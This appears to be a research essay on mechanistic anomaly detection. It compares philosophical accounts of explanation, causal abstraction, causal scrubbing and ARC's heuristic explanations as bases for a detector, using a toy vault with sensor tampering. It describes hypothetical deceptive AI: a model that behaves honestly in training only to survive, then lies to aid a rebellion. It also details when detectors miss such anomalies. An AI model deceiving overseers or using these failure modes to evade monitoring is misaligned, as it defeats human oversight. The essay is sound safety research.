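In 1981 Kitcher noticed another way to unify statements without explaining them. The pattern "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted statement, derives them all, but it isn't stringent. Suppose we restrict α to the conclusions of a respectable pattern, such as Mendel's. The new pattern is at least as stringent as Mendel's and has the same conclusions, yet it derives each conclusion from itself. Philosophers call this spurious unification.

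Kitcher proposed banning any pattern that could derive every sentence if we relaxed its filling instructions. Gijsbers argues that this rule excludes some good explanations and permits some bad ones. It excludes the explanation that a rose is red because John planted it and he plants only red roses, if we write it as "α; if α then β; so β". It permits "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", because that pattern can only derive sentences saying that something is bigger than the moon.

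The same trick would make a detector useless. The pattern "The camera reports a diamond on input x, therefore the camera reports a diamond on input x" passes Kitcher's test. A detector using it would flag every new report of a diamond if x can only be a trusted input, and none if x can be any input.

Schurz and Lambert avoid the problem by counting the facts that remain underived, since deriving a fact from itself doesn't reduce that number. In our example, the presence of the diamond on each input lets us derive two readings, so 5,000 facts about the diamond, plus a few general facts about the sensors, replace 10,000 facts about readings. When two separate faults produce the readings, we need two facts to derive two readings, so there is no reduction. A detector that checked for this reduction could therefore flag double failures as well, even if the store contained the fault pattern.

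The unification account would have more trouble with a thief who has a single plan to fool both sensors. If the plan counts as one fact, it reduces the number of separate facts we must accept as much as the diamond does. Filan raises the same objection to Xu, and Schurz and Lambert's method of counting doesn't settle whether we must also count the thief's separate actions on the camera and the scale.

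### Can a network be too complex to explain?

All this assumes that a neural network's behaviour has a unifying explanation. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that complexity never makes something less explainable. They defend this claim on four accounts of explanation: Hempel's two forms of covering-law explanation, Salmon's causal-mechanical model and the more recent mechanistic account. A valid argument stays valid with more premises, and a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism. Complexity can make an explanation harder to understand, but they treat understanding as separate from explainability.

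Their example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast density. It agreed with expert assessments on 77% of test images across four categories, and on 90% once a hospital was using it. They say the forward pass meets Hempel's standard for explaining one of the network's classifications.

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts their conclusion for those four accounts but points out that they left out unification. Complexity does matter on Kitcher's account, because an explanation gets worse as it needs more patterns to reach the same conclusions. Prasetya treats the weights as schematic premises. The mammogram network's premises are stringent, but it has far too many of them for conclusions that concern only breast density. Prasetya concludes that networks like this one are not explainable in the unificationist sense unless somebody finds a smaller set of principles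 from which we can derive the weights. Erasmus and Brunet have published a response.

Prasetya's conclusion depends on counting each weight as a separate schematic premise. Kitcher's definitions seem to allow a different count. In Newtonian mechanics, we fill in the masses and positions of particular planets without treating each planet as a new pattern. We could likewise fill in the weights of each unit in a pattern that is roughly "each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by their weights, and applies a fixed function to the total". A network would then need only a handful of patterns, however many weights it had.

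If we count patterns this way, complexity doesn't prevent explanation. But the explanation doesn't help a detector, because the same few patterns cover every output of the network, including those that a backdoor produces. If we count as Prasetya does, the trusted outputs have no unifying explanation. A detector based on unification needs patterns that are more specific than the arithmetic of a layer and more general than a list of weights.

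### A formula for unification

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out to measure how well interpretability methods meet demands like this one. Their framework lists explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. As well as Hempel's preference for general laws, the list includes simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary, meaning that small changes to the explanation make it fit the data worse or make it more complex. They define unification by comparing the probability that an explanation E gives to several observations together with the probability it would give if it treated them separately:

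Unif(E) = expected value of log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … ) ]

The expectation is over the data that would occur if E were true. If E treats the observations as unrelated, the ratio is always 1 and the score is 0. Co-explanation is the same logarithm computed on the observed data.

We can calculate both scores for the two-sensor example. Let x₁ and x₂ be the camera and scale readings on one input, and let E be the explanation that one diamond sets off both sensors, with the error rates given earlier. Each sensor reports a diamond with probability 0.505.

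| Readings | Probability under E | Probability if unrelated | Log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report a diamond | 0.50005 | 0.255025 | 0.97 |
| Neither does | 0.49005 | 0.245025 | 1.00 |
| Camera only | 0.00495 | 0.249975 | −5.66 |
| Scale only | 0.00495 | 0.249975 | −5.66 |

If we weight each logarithm by its probability under E and add the results, we get a unification score of about 0.92. The highest possible score for two on-or-off readings is 1, so the diamond explanation does very well. An explanation on which the sensors go off for unrelated reasons scores 0.

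If we replace "a diamond is in the vault" with "a thief is carrying out a plan to fool both sensors" and keep all the probabilities the same, the score is still 0.92, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the readings. When both sensors report a diamond, the co-explanation score is 0.97 whichever story is true. We can therefore use the formula to find that the two readings have something in common, but not whether it is a diamond or a thief. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, however, intend unification as one virtue among many, and they also require a valid explanation to describe the causal steps inside the model.

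They assessed four methods and found that unification and co-explanation are often neglected. One method groups a model's inputs or internal activity into clusters. Another uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activity as a combination of a few features from a learned list. The others are circuit analysis, which looks for the components responsible for a particular behaviour, and compact proofs. Sparse autoencoders get some credit for co-explanation because the same list of features has to account for all the activity in a layer. Circuit analysis does poorly because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and give no special weight to an explanation that shares components with the explanation of a related task.

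So current methods don't provide the set of shared patterns that our detection rule requires, though there is some evidence that networks contain such patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of induction heads, components that language models reuse for many different tasks. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it earlier.

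## The mechanistic account, on which a normal output is produced by the same parts in the same way

The unification formula gave a diamond and a thief's plan the same score because it used only the probabilities of the readings, not how the readings came about. The mechanistic account explains a reading by how it came about, so an output is normal if the same parts produced it in the same way as on the trusted set. To use this standard, we need to know what the parts of a neural network are and how alike two ways of producing an output must be to count as the same.

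### From causal processes to mechanisms

The modern account starts with Wesley Salmon's *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). For Salmon, explaining an event means finding its place among causal processes and interactions. A process is something that keeps its characteristics over time, such as a diamond lying in a vault or a ray of light traveling to a camera. In an interaction, processes meet and change each other in lasting ways, as when the light bounces off the diamond.

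Salmon distinguished causal processes from things that only look like them by testing whether they can carry a mark, meaning a local change that persists without further intervention. A scratch on the diamond will still be there an hour later, but a scratch drawn on one frame of the vault's footage won't appear in the next, because the image in one frame doesn't produce the image in the next.

Christopher Hitchcock later objected that we can't learn which features of a process matter to the outcome just by tracing it. Salmon also wrote little about how to explain what a system does by its internal causal structure. A later group of philosophers, often called the new mechanists, took up that task using examples from biology. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes".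 When one neuron signals to another, the entities include the molecules that the first cell releases and the receptors on the second. The activities include drifting across the gap and binding to the receptors. The organisation matters because the cells have to be close enough for the molecules to get across.

Machamer and colleagues add that a mechanism works in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part. Later mechanists dropped this requirement to allow for mechanisms that work only once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). On the looser definition, a thief's one-off tampering also counts as a mechanism. An output can therefore have a mechanism without being normal, so a detector has to compare that mechanism with the one behind the trusted outputs.

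### Tests for causes and for parts

Many mechanists borrow their notion of cause from James Woodward, who defines causes by what would happen under an intervention. By this test, as stated in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. The intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.

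In the two-sensor example, the camera and the scale nearly always agree, but forcing the camera to report a diamond doesn't change the reading on the scale. Taking the diamond away changes both readings. So the diamond causes both, and neither reading causes the other.

Carl Craver extended this idea in 2007 to test whether something is a working part of a mechanism. A component qualifies if it lies inside the system, if changing its activity can change the system's behavior, and if changing the system's behavior can change the component's activity. For example, a roundworm backs away when something touches its head. Researchers can disable a touch-sensing neuron to see whether the worm still retreats, stimulate the neuron to see whether the worm retreats without a touch, and touch the head to see whether the neuron fires.

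Critics replied that nobody can change a whole's behaviour without changing its parts, so Craver's test breaks Woodward's rule about other routes. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer that touching the head changes the conditions that start the mechanism, not the whole mechanism at once. On their reading, the three experiments together show that the neuron lies causally between the touch and the retreat. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that this removes the confusion. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* accepts that it does, but argues that being a part is then only being a causal intermediary. This objection would matter little for a detector, which is used to find the causal intermediaries between an input and an output.

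Craver and colleagues added a more important condition to the test. It requires the activity in the different experiments to be of the same kind and to fall within overlapping ranges. Suppose the neuron fires in oscillating bursts when something touches the worm, but an experimenter stimulates it with a steady 80 pulses per second. We might call both "activation", but we can learn little about one from an experiment on the other. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind, and a detector needs one.

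### The case for the account

Identical outputs can have different mechanisms, and a detector is meant to find that difference. When the diamond is in the vault, light from it reaches the camera and its weight presses on the scale. After the thief has tampered with both sensors, neither happens, although the readings are the same. Mechanistic descriptions of the two cases therefore differ, and we can see this without ranking laws or counting patterns.

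The account also gives a reason for Xu's reply to Filan about the thief's single plan. Under this account, we have to follow the process from the plan to each reading, and that process includes one change to the camera and another to the scale. Rare sensor errors and skilled thieves also don't lead to wrong classifications, because the classification doesn't depend on the output's probability.

Neural networks suit this approach better than worms do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene on any internal value at any point. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one that also matches its intermediate steps. Only the second kind can help tell apart two routes to the same output.

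A common intervention is to copy an internal value from one run of a model into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying a value from the Italian run into the French one changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that value helps determine which city the model names. The experiment does not show why the model names a city at all, because it does so in both runs.

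### Two explanations of the same model

To see how researchers test a whole proposed mechanism, suppose the model that predicts the sensor readings has three internal variables:

- **d** is on if the model represents a diamond as being in the vault.
- **c** is on if it represents the camera as reporting a diamond regardless, because of a fault or tampering.
- **s** is the same for the scale.

The model predicts a report from the camera if d or c is on, and one from the scale if d or s is on. As before, f is 1 when the model predicts both reports. The short explanation of f is that it is 1 exactly when d is on. The full explanation is that f is 1 when d is on or when c and s are both on.

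| Input | d | c | s | f, short explanation | f, full explanation | f, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | on | off | off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond absent, sensors working | off | off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond absent, camera faulty | off | on | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond absent, scale faulty | off | off | on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond absent, thief tampers with both | off | on | on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

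The curated trusted set contains only the first four kinds of input, so the two explanations give the same value for f on every input in it. The short explanation gives the wrong value for the theft, and a detector can treat that error as an alarm. The full explanation gives the right value, so a detector that only checked whether its explanation still worked would pass the output.

### Causal abstraction

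One might hope that interventions would tell us which explanation to use. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed for neural networks, treats an explanation as a simple algorithm that the network carries out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe how researchers test such a claim:

1. They write down the algorithm and its variables.
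2. They say which neurons hold each variable, and which patterns of activity stand for each of its values.
3. They run the network on one input, then copy in the neurons for one variable from a run on another input.
4. They make the same change to the variable in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

The score is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. A perfect score means the algorithm's variables and the network's neurons respond to every swap in the same way.

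The short explanation, whose only variable is d, gets a perfect score in our example. If we copy d from a run with a diamond into a run without one, f changes from 0 to 1, as the explanation predicts. The opposite swap changes f from 1 to 0, as long as no trusted input has both faults at once. The full explanation also gets a perfect score, because it describes exactly what the model computes.

A more demanding test separates the two explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that the theory of causal abstraction, unlike the usual score, requires an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving any out. If we take a run with no diamond and copy in c from a run with a faulty camera and s from a run with a faulty scale, f is 1 although d is off. Leaving c and s out of the short explanation was therefore unjustified. The stricter test favours the full explanation,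 which covers the theft.

Interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that copying values into a network may switch on dormant pathways, which the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. Wu and colleagues replied that we can still use such explanations to predict and control the model's behaviour. That may not be enough for a detector, because we want it to detect when the network uses a pathway that was dormant throughout the trusted set.

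### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It tests whether the details an explanation leaves out affect the model's behaviour. If a part of the network is irrelevant according to the explanation, replacing its activity with its activity on a randomly chosen input should make no difference. If a part matters only through some feature, its activity should be replaceable with its activity on any input that shares the feature. The researcher makes all the replacements that the explanation allows and measures how much of the model's behaviour is preserved.

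Under the short explanation, we can replace c and s freely. Suppose each is on in 1% of trusted runs, and we draw their values from separate runs. Both will be on in one draw in 10,000, and this changes f only when there is no diamond, which is true half the time. The short explanation therefore preserves f in 99.995% of cases. Most researchers would accept an explanation with that success rate, but the few cases where it fails are the ones that resemble the theft.

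An average can also hide larger failures. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues on circuits, the subsets of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a task. A circuit may closely match the whole network's average performance on a task and still be a poor guide to how the network handles any individual input, which matters because a detector has to judge individual inputs.

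Both methods score an explanation over a dataset. Using them on a single new input is our extension. For causal abstraction, we read the variables from the new run, compute the algorithm's output and compare it with the model's. For causal scrubbing, we replace whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from trusted runs, and check whether the output stays the same. If we use the short explanation on the theft, f falls from 1 to 0 in all but 1 in 10,000 draws, so the detector raises an alarm. If we use the full explanation, we may replace c and s only with values from runs where they are also on, so f stays at 1 and the detector misses the theft.

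We can still use the full explanation to catch the thief if we ask which parts made a difference on this occasion. On a trusted input with a diamond, turning d off changes f, and changing c or s does nothing. On the stolen diamond's input, d is already off, and turning off either c or s changes f. The overall mechanism is the same in both cases, but different parts of it produce the output, so "the same parts in the same way" has to refer to the parts that produced this particular output. Even then, if a thief tampers with both sensors before removing the diamond, all three variables are on, and no single change affects f. Dividing the credit among such reasons is one of the problems heuristic explanations are meant to solve.

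### Finding the parts

Our imaginary model had three clearly defined variables, but real networks don't come with labelled parts. Sharkey and colleagues report that the obvious candidates for parts don't work well. Individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads, the components that move information between words. Whole layers are too coarse, and some of what a model represents seems to be spread over several layers.

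The most popular alternative is to use the features that sparse autoencoders and similar tools find. These features, also called latents, are often easier to interpret, but they leave out some of the model's internal activity. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. The latents also depend on the data used to find them. In one case, an autoencoder trained on general text had no good latent for refusing a harmful request, but one trained on chats did.

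A larger problem is that features aren't mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues write that current methods identify "active latents, but not active mechanisms", because the network's parameters implement its mechanisms and the latents describe only the activity that goes in and comes out. Suppose a model has a latent for "both sensors will report a diamond". It would be active both on a normal night and on the night of the theft, so a detector built on latents would need other latents that happened to differ between the two nights.

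Mechanistic anomaly detection may mainly need better ways of dividing networks into mechanisms. It may not need a deep understanding of what each mechanism does, as long as the detector can recognise when an unfamiliar one is active. This requires much less than a full explanation of the model, but it still depends on having the right parts.

### Many mechanisms that pass the same tests

Even when researchers can examine every possible set of parts, testing them may not narrow the options to one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where only one is 1. The network had just two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a nearly exhaustive search was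 possible.

They searched in the two ways that interpretability researchers use. In one search, they listed every subset of the network that could compute XOR perfectly by itself, and then every consistent way of reading each subset's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. In the other, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches that scored perfectly under interventions, including some for each algorithm.

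The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

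These networks are very small, and XOR has only four basic inputs on which explanations could disagree. The counts also don't measure how many of the explanations would disagree about a new input. If two explanations always lead to the same alarms, it doesn't matter which one the detector uses. But our short and full explanations show that two explanations with perfect scores on the trusted set can still disagree in ways that matter a great deal.

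Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the ones we have let us predict and control the model. This is reasonable for many purposes, but a detector's designer can't tell from prediction on trusted inputs which explanation to apply to new ones. Choosing the simplest explanation would help in our example by selecting the short one, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

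Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every model has a unique ideal explanation, consisting of its internal computations over the representations it has learned. This is compatible with the XOR results, because one explanation could be correct even if our tests fail to distinguish it from thousands of others. Philosophers of mechanism similarly distinguish a model of how something could work from a model of how it actually works.

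Researchers have also run into this problem outside such exhaustive searches. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues both studied the networks that combine rearrangements of objects, which Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later studied too. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks sort the rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move a particular object to a particular place, and work out the answer from the classes. The teams disagreed about how the networks produced their outputs even though, with five objects, there are only 14,400 pairs to combine and anyone can check every output. Sharkey and colleagues list the two studies among the cases where different approaches gave different interpretations of the same phenomenon.

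### How much detail counts as "the same way"

Suppose we knew every causal connection in a network. We would still have to decide how finely to describe it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the mechanists have given no principle for this. Her example is a neuron that releases signalling molecules when other signalling molecules reach it, and she describes it in four ways:

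- The textbook model describes channels in the cell's membrane that open in turn and let charged particles through.
- Another model includes a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the process but has no effect on it.
- A third divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- The last describes the movement of every atom.

All four are true, but only the textbook model seems to be a good explanation. Woodward's test can rule out the vibration, because changing it wouldn't change the outcome. The "quarter-neurons" are harder to exclude, because researchers can detect and manipulate them, and their properties are stable enough to account for what the neuron does. They also pass Craver's test for parts, since changing what a quarter does can change what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes what each quarter does. If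 we required the parts with the most stable properties, we would end up with the entities of basic physics.

Mechanists often recommend describing a system one level below the behaviour they want to explain. Franklin-Hall replies that we can't identify that level until we know which parts are the real components. Machamer and colleagues say that explanations stop at whatever researchers in a field consider unproblematic, which fairly describes what biologists do. Researchers have not yet agreed where an explanation of a neural network should stop.

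The choice determines which outputs a detector flags. We could divide a 48-layer network into four blocks of 12 layers, and each block would pass Craver's test. If "the same way" meant only that each block passed its result to the next, every output would count as normal, including the theft. If it meant that every neuron had exactly the same activity as in some trusted run, almost every new input would be flagged.

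We face the same choice when deciding how far back to trace a mechanism. Suppose a robber breaks in and the new wall keeps the diamond safe. If our explanation begins with d, the model's representation of a diamond in the vault, the mechanism has not changed and the detector passes the output. If it begins one step earlier, with whatever turned d on, the robber and the wall are new parts of the mechanism and the detector raises a false alarm. But if we always begin with d, we miss any anomaly that turns d on for a bad reason, such as a fake that the model represents as a diamond.

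## Heuristic explanations, the standard proposed by the Alignment Research Center

The theft counts as an anomaly under the short explanation of the sensor model but not under the full one. ARC proposes to start from the full explanation, measure how much of the behaviour each reason accounts for, and test what happens when reasons that account for very little are left out. This requires quantitative explanations, which ARC hopes to get from heuristic explanations.

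### Estimates that an argument can revise

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians estimate quantities they can't calculate. If we know how probable A and B are but nothing about how they are related, we treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities to estimate the probability of both. This presumption of independence is only a default, and we can revise the estimate if we find a connection between A and B.

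Their first example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near 10,000 is prime with probability 1/ln(10,000), or about 0.109. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 0.109 × 0.109, or about 0.012, so we should expect 1.2 twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. But if x is prime it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3 and by larger primes mostly lowers the estimate. Together, the known connections raise the estimate by about 30%, to roughly 1.6.

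There are actually four pairs. Four or more would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, so this is a little surprising but gives little reason to look for another connection. For pairs of the form x and x + 1, the same first step also gives 1.2, but the estimate then drops to zero because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. A program that checks proofs, by contrast, gives no verdict until it has a complete proof. In the two-sensor example, the estimator's default guess for the rate at which both sensors report a diamond would be 0.255, which we get by treating them as independent. If we then point out that both readings depend on whether the diamond is there, the estimate goes up. The diamond's presence has a variance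 of 0.25 and raises each sensor's chance of reporting a diamond by 0.99, so the connection adds 0.25 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.245, which brings the estimate to the true rate of 0.50005. ARC's main method for neural networks, cumulant propagation, does much the same thing layer by layer. It carries forward the mean and variance of each neuron's activity, the covariances between neurons, and sometimes more complicated statistics.

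Running the model on a thousand inputs would be an easier way to estimate how often f is 1, but it wouldn't explain why f is 1 about half the time. The estimate would be the same even if somebody had scrambled the model's code beyond recognition without changing its outputs. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of estimate inductive and want a deductive one instead, though they can't define the difference formally. A detector needs the deductive kind because it has to compare the reasons for a model's outputs.

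Nobody has yet built a satisfactory general estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good one should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and their best attempt sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

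Even a good estimator could be misled by valid arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. Our estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made our estimate worse. Someone who chose which valid arguments to show us could usually exploit this, which would be a problem if an untrusted AI system supplied the arguments.

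### Surprise accounting

Many different sets of arguments may give the right estimate, so ARC also needs a way to score explanations. Jacob Hilton described one in 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The first term counts the bits needed to state the explanation, or how many coincidences it contains. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation, and a lower total is better.

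Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of input values. Without an explanation, this would be a coincidence like 256 coins all landing heads.

We might first notice that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this takes one bit to state. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. Next, we might notice a pattern in where the NOT gates are in the two halves. The pattern takes 15 bits to state and implies that the halves disagree slightly more often than not, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. With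 these seven extra bits, we can see that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE.

| Structure in the explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The OR gate and the NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of these and the AND/OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

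On balance, the NOT pattern improves the explanation only slightly, but we need it for the last step, so a search that kept only large improvements would have stopped too early. The final explanation happens to be a proof, but for a circuit that computed a cryptographic hash function, we would not expect to do better than treating the output as random.

Surprise accounting also gives a way to decide when a list of facts counts as an explanation. If a network has memorised some facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total surprise.

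We can apply the same method to the two sensors. The diamond explanation saves about 0.92 bits per input compared with treating the sensors as unrelated, or 9,200 bits over 10,000 inputs, so it is worth having if we can state it in fewer than 9,200 bits. The 0.92 is the unification score from before, so a thief's plan with the same probabilities would again save just as many bits. But ARC also wants the explanation to derive the readings from the model's weights. If the model represents diamonds and tampering separately, that derivation will go through different parts of the network for each.

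### Dropping reasons to find an anomaly

Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center describes how to turn an explanation into a detector. In the simplest case, a behaviour has N separate reasons, which produce it with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, but has prepared the trusted set carefully enough to be confident that the bad ones together account for less than a small fraction ε of the behaviour. Any set of reasons S that accounts for the rest could then be the complete set of good reasons:

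sum of p_k over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

Christiano calls such a set "plausibly good". A sub-explanation keeps only the reasons in S. When a new input arrives, the detector searches for the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the output least well, and flags the input if that sub-explanation fails to account for it.

In the two-sensor example, the diamond produces two reports with probability 0.5 and coincident faults do so with probability 0.00005. The curator has removed every double fault from the trusted set, but the explanation will include them anyway. If each sensor has a fault 1% of the time and we presume that the faults are independent, both must sometimes have one at once. With ε = 0.001, there are three sub-explanations to consider:

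| Reasons kept | Share of joint reports | Plausibly good? | Covers the readings when there is no diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and coincident faults | 100% | yes | yes |
| Diamond only | 99.99% | yes | no |
| Coincident faults only | 0.01% | no | yes |

When both sensors report a diamond that isn't there, "diamond only" is plausibly good but doesn't cover the readings, so the detector flags the input. It also flags the input if a thief has tampered with both sensors, because our model uses the same variables for faults and tampering. If the diamond is there, both plausibly good sub-explanations cover the readings, so the input passes.

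The rule also handles the case where a thief tampers with both sensors before taking the diamond. Changing one variable at a time could not settle this case. Under the rule, the detector flags the input only after the diamond is gone, which is what the owner wants.

The detector can fail if ε is too small or too large. If ε were below 0.0001, we couldn't drop the coincident faults and the detector would miss the theft. But a larger ε may let us drop harmless reasons too. Suppose the diamond stays in place for one of 1,000 equally common reasons, all harmless. Each accounts for just under 0.1% of the joint reports, so we can drop any one of them. Every ordinary input depends on one of these reasons, and the sub-explanation without that reason is plausibly good, so the detector would raise a false alarm every time the diamond was safe.

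Lowering ε to 0.0005 would solve the problem here, but no ε would work if there were 10,000 equally common reasons. Each would account for exactly as many joint reports as the coincident faults do, so we couldn't drop the faults and keep the rest. In general, when each output has a single reason, the detector flags every input whose reason has a share of ε or less. The false alarm rate is the combined share of all the rare but harmless reasons, which could be negligible or enormous.

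Christiano recognises this problem, giving an example with a billion reasons, but considers it mild and manageable. One remedy is to make ε smaller. Another is to ask the AI system for a varied collection of plans whose reasons occur in roughly their normal proportions, so that dropping any one reason would leave nearly all of the collection explained. Christiano thinks false alarms are a more severe problem when a harmless output has a reason that never occurred in training.

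### What counts as one reason

The rule works only if we can't drop individual cases. The trusted set contains 5,000 inputs on which both sensors report a diamond. If a sub-explanation could leave out any cases we chose, we could remove five of these inputs and still keep 99.9%, or even keep all 5,000 and exclude only the new input. A plausibly good sub-explanation would then always fail to cover the new input, and the detector would flag every new input. Christiano therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like choosing terms from a sum rather than training a classifier that can label any case good or bad.

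It isn't obvious what counts as a term. We could divide "a diamond is in the vault" by the minute of the day into 1,440 reasons, each with a share of about 0.07%, and then drop any of them. Surprise accounting suggests a reason not to divide it this way, since 1,440 reasons take more bits to state than one and leave just as much unexplained. This is our own argument, and ARC has not settled which sub-explanations to allow. Real explanations also don't divide neatly into separate reasons whose probabilities we can add, though Christiano was optimistic in 2022 that the idea would extend to them.

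The same question determines whether the detector would catch a deceptive model. Christiano imagines a model that wants to produce paperclips and predicts videos accurately in training only because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. Later it gives false answers to help start a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but Christiano hopes they still count as different because the detector explains why the answers vary. In training, the answers vary with what the model believes about the videos, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas in the rebellion they vary with what is strategically useful.

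A former ARC researcher, who left in January 2025, is unsure that this works. If we describe reasons broadly enough, a model that seeks power behaves well and later betrays us for the same reason, because each was the best way to gain power at the time. Describing reasons narrowly enough that the betrayal counts as having a different one may also flag a lot of harmless behaviour. Christiano's distinction seems right for the paperclip model, but it requires an explanation in which the decision to be honest appears as a separate step.

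### Expectation, economy and derivation from the weights

Christiano and colleagues mention the large philosophical literature on whether proofs explain but don't try to engage with it. The following comparison is ours.

Like Hempel, ARC thinks a good explanation should lead us to expect what happened, but ARC doesn't require a valid argument from true premises. A proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves out, whereas a heuristic explanation assumes that things are unrelated until somebody shows a connection. This can make its estimates much more useful. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the same kind of model that Gross and colleagues used for their compact proofs, and the estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But such estimates can be badly wrong if nobody notices an important connection.

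ARC's idea of economy resembles Kitcher's, but surprise accounting measures both the number of patterns and their stringency in bits. An extra pattern takes more bits to state, and a looser pattern leaves more surprise remaining. The choice of explanation still isn't completely objective, because the number of bits depends on the language used to state the explanation.

ARC takes from the mechanistic account the requirement that an explanation follow the computation through the model's weights, but it doesn't expect the parts to mean anything to a human reader. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman writes that an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would use it to produce estimates. This may be enough for a detector, since a program could check whether the explanation of the model's normal behavior still applies without anyone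 understanding it.

### The difficulty of finding explanations

In *Returning to ARC*, published in the summer of 2026, Christiano describes the programme as resting mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Mathematics offers some evidence for this. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, although a simple heuristic argument predicts that it almost certainly does. The argument fails because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, a similar heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler had conjectured that there were none, but Noam Elkies disproved this in 1988.

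The second bet is that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than finding the network. Christiano calls this bet much riskier than the first and puts its probability below 50%.

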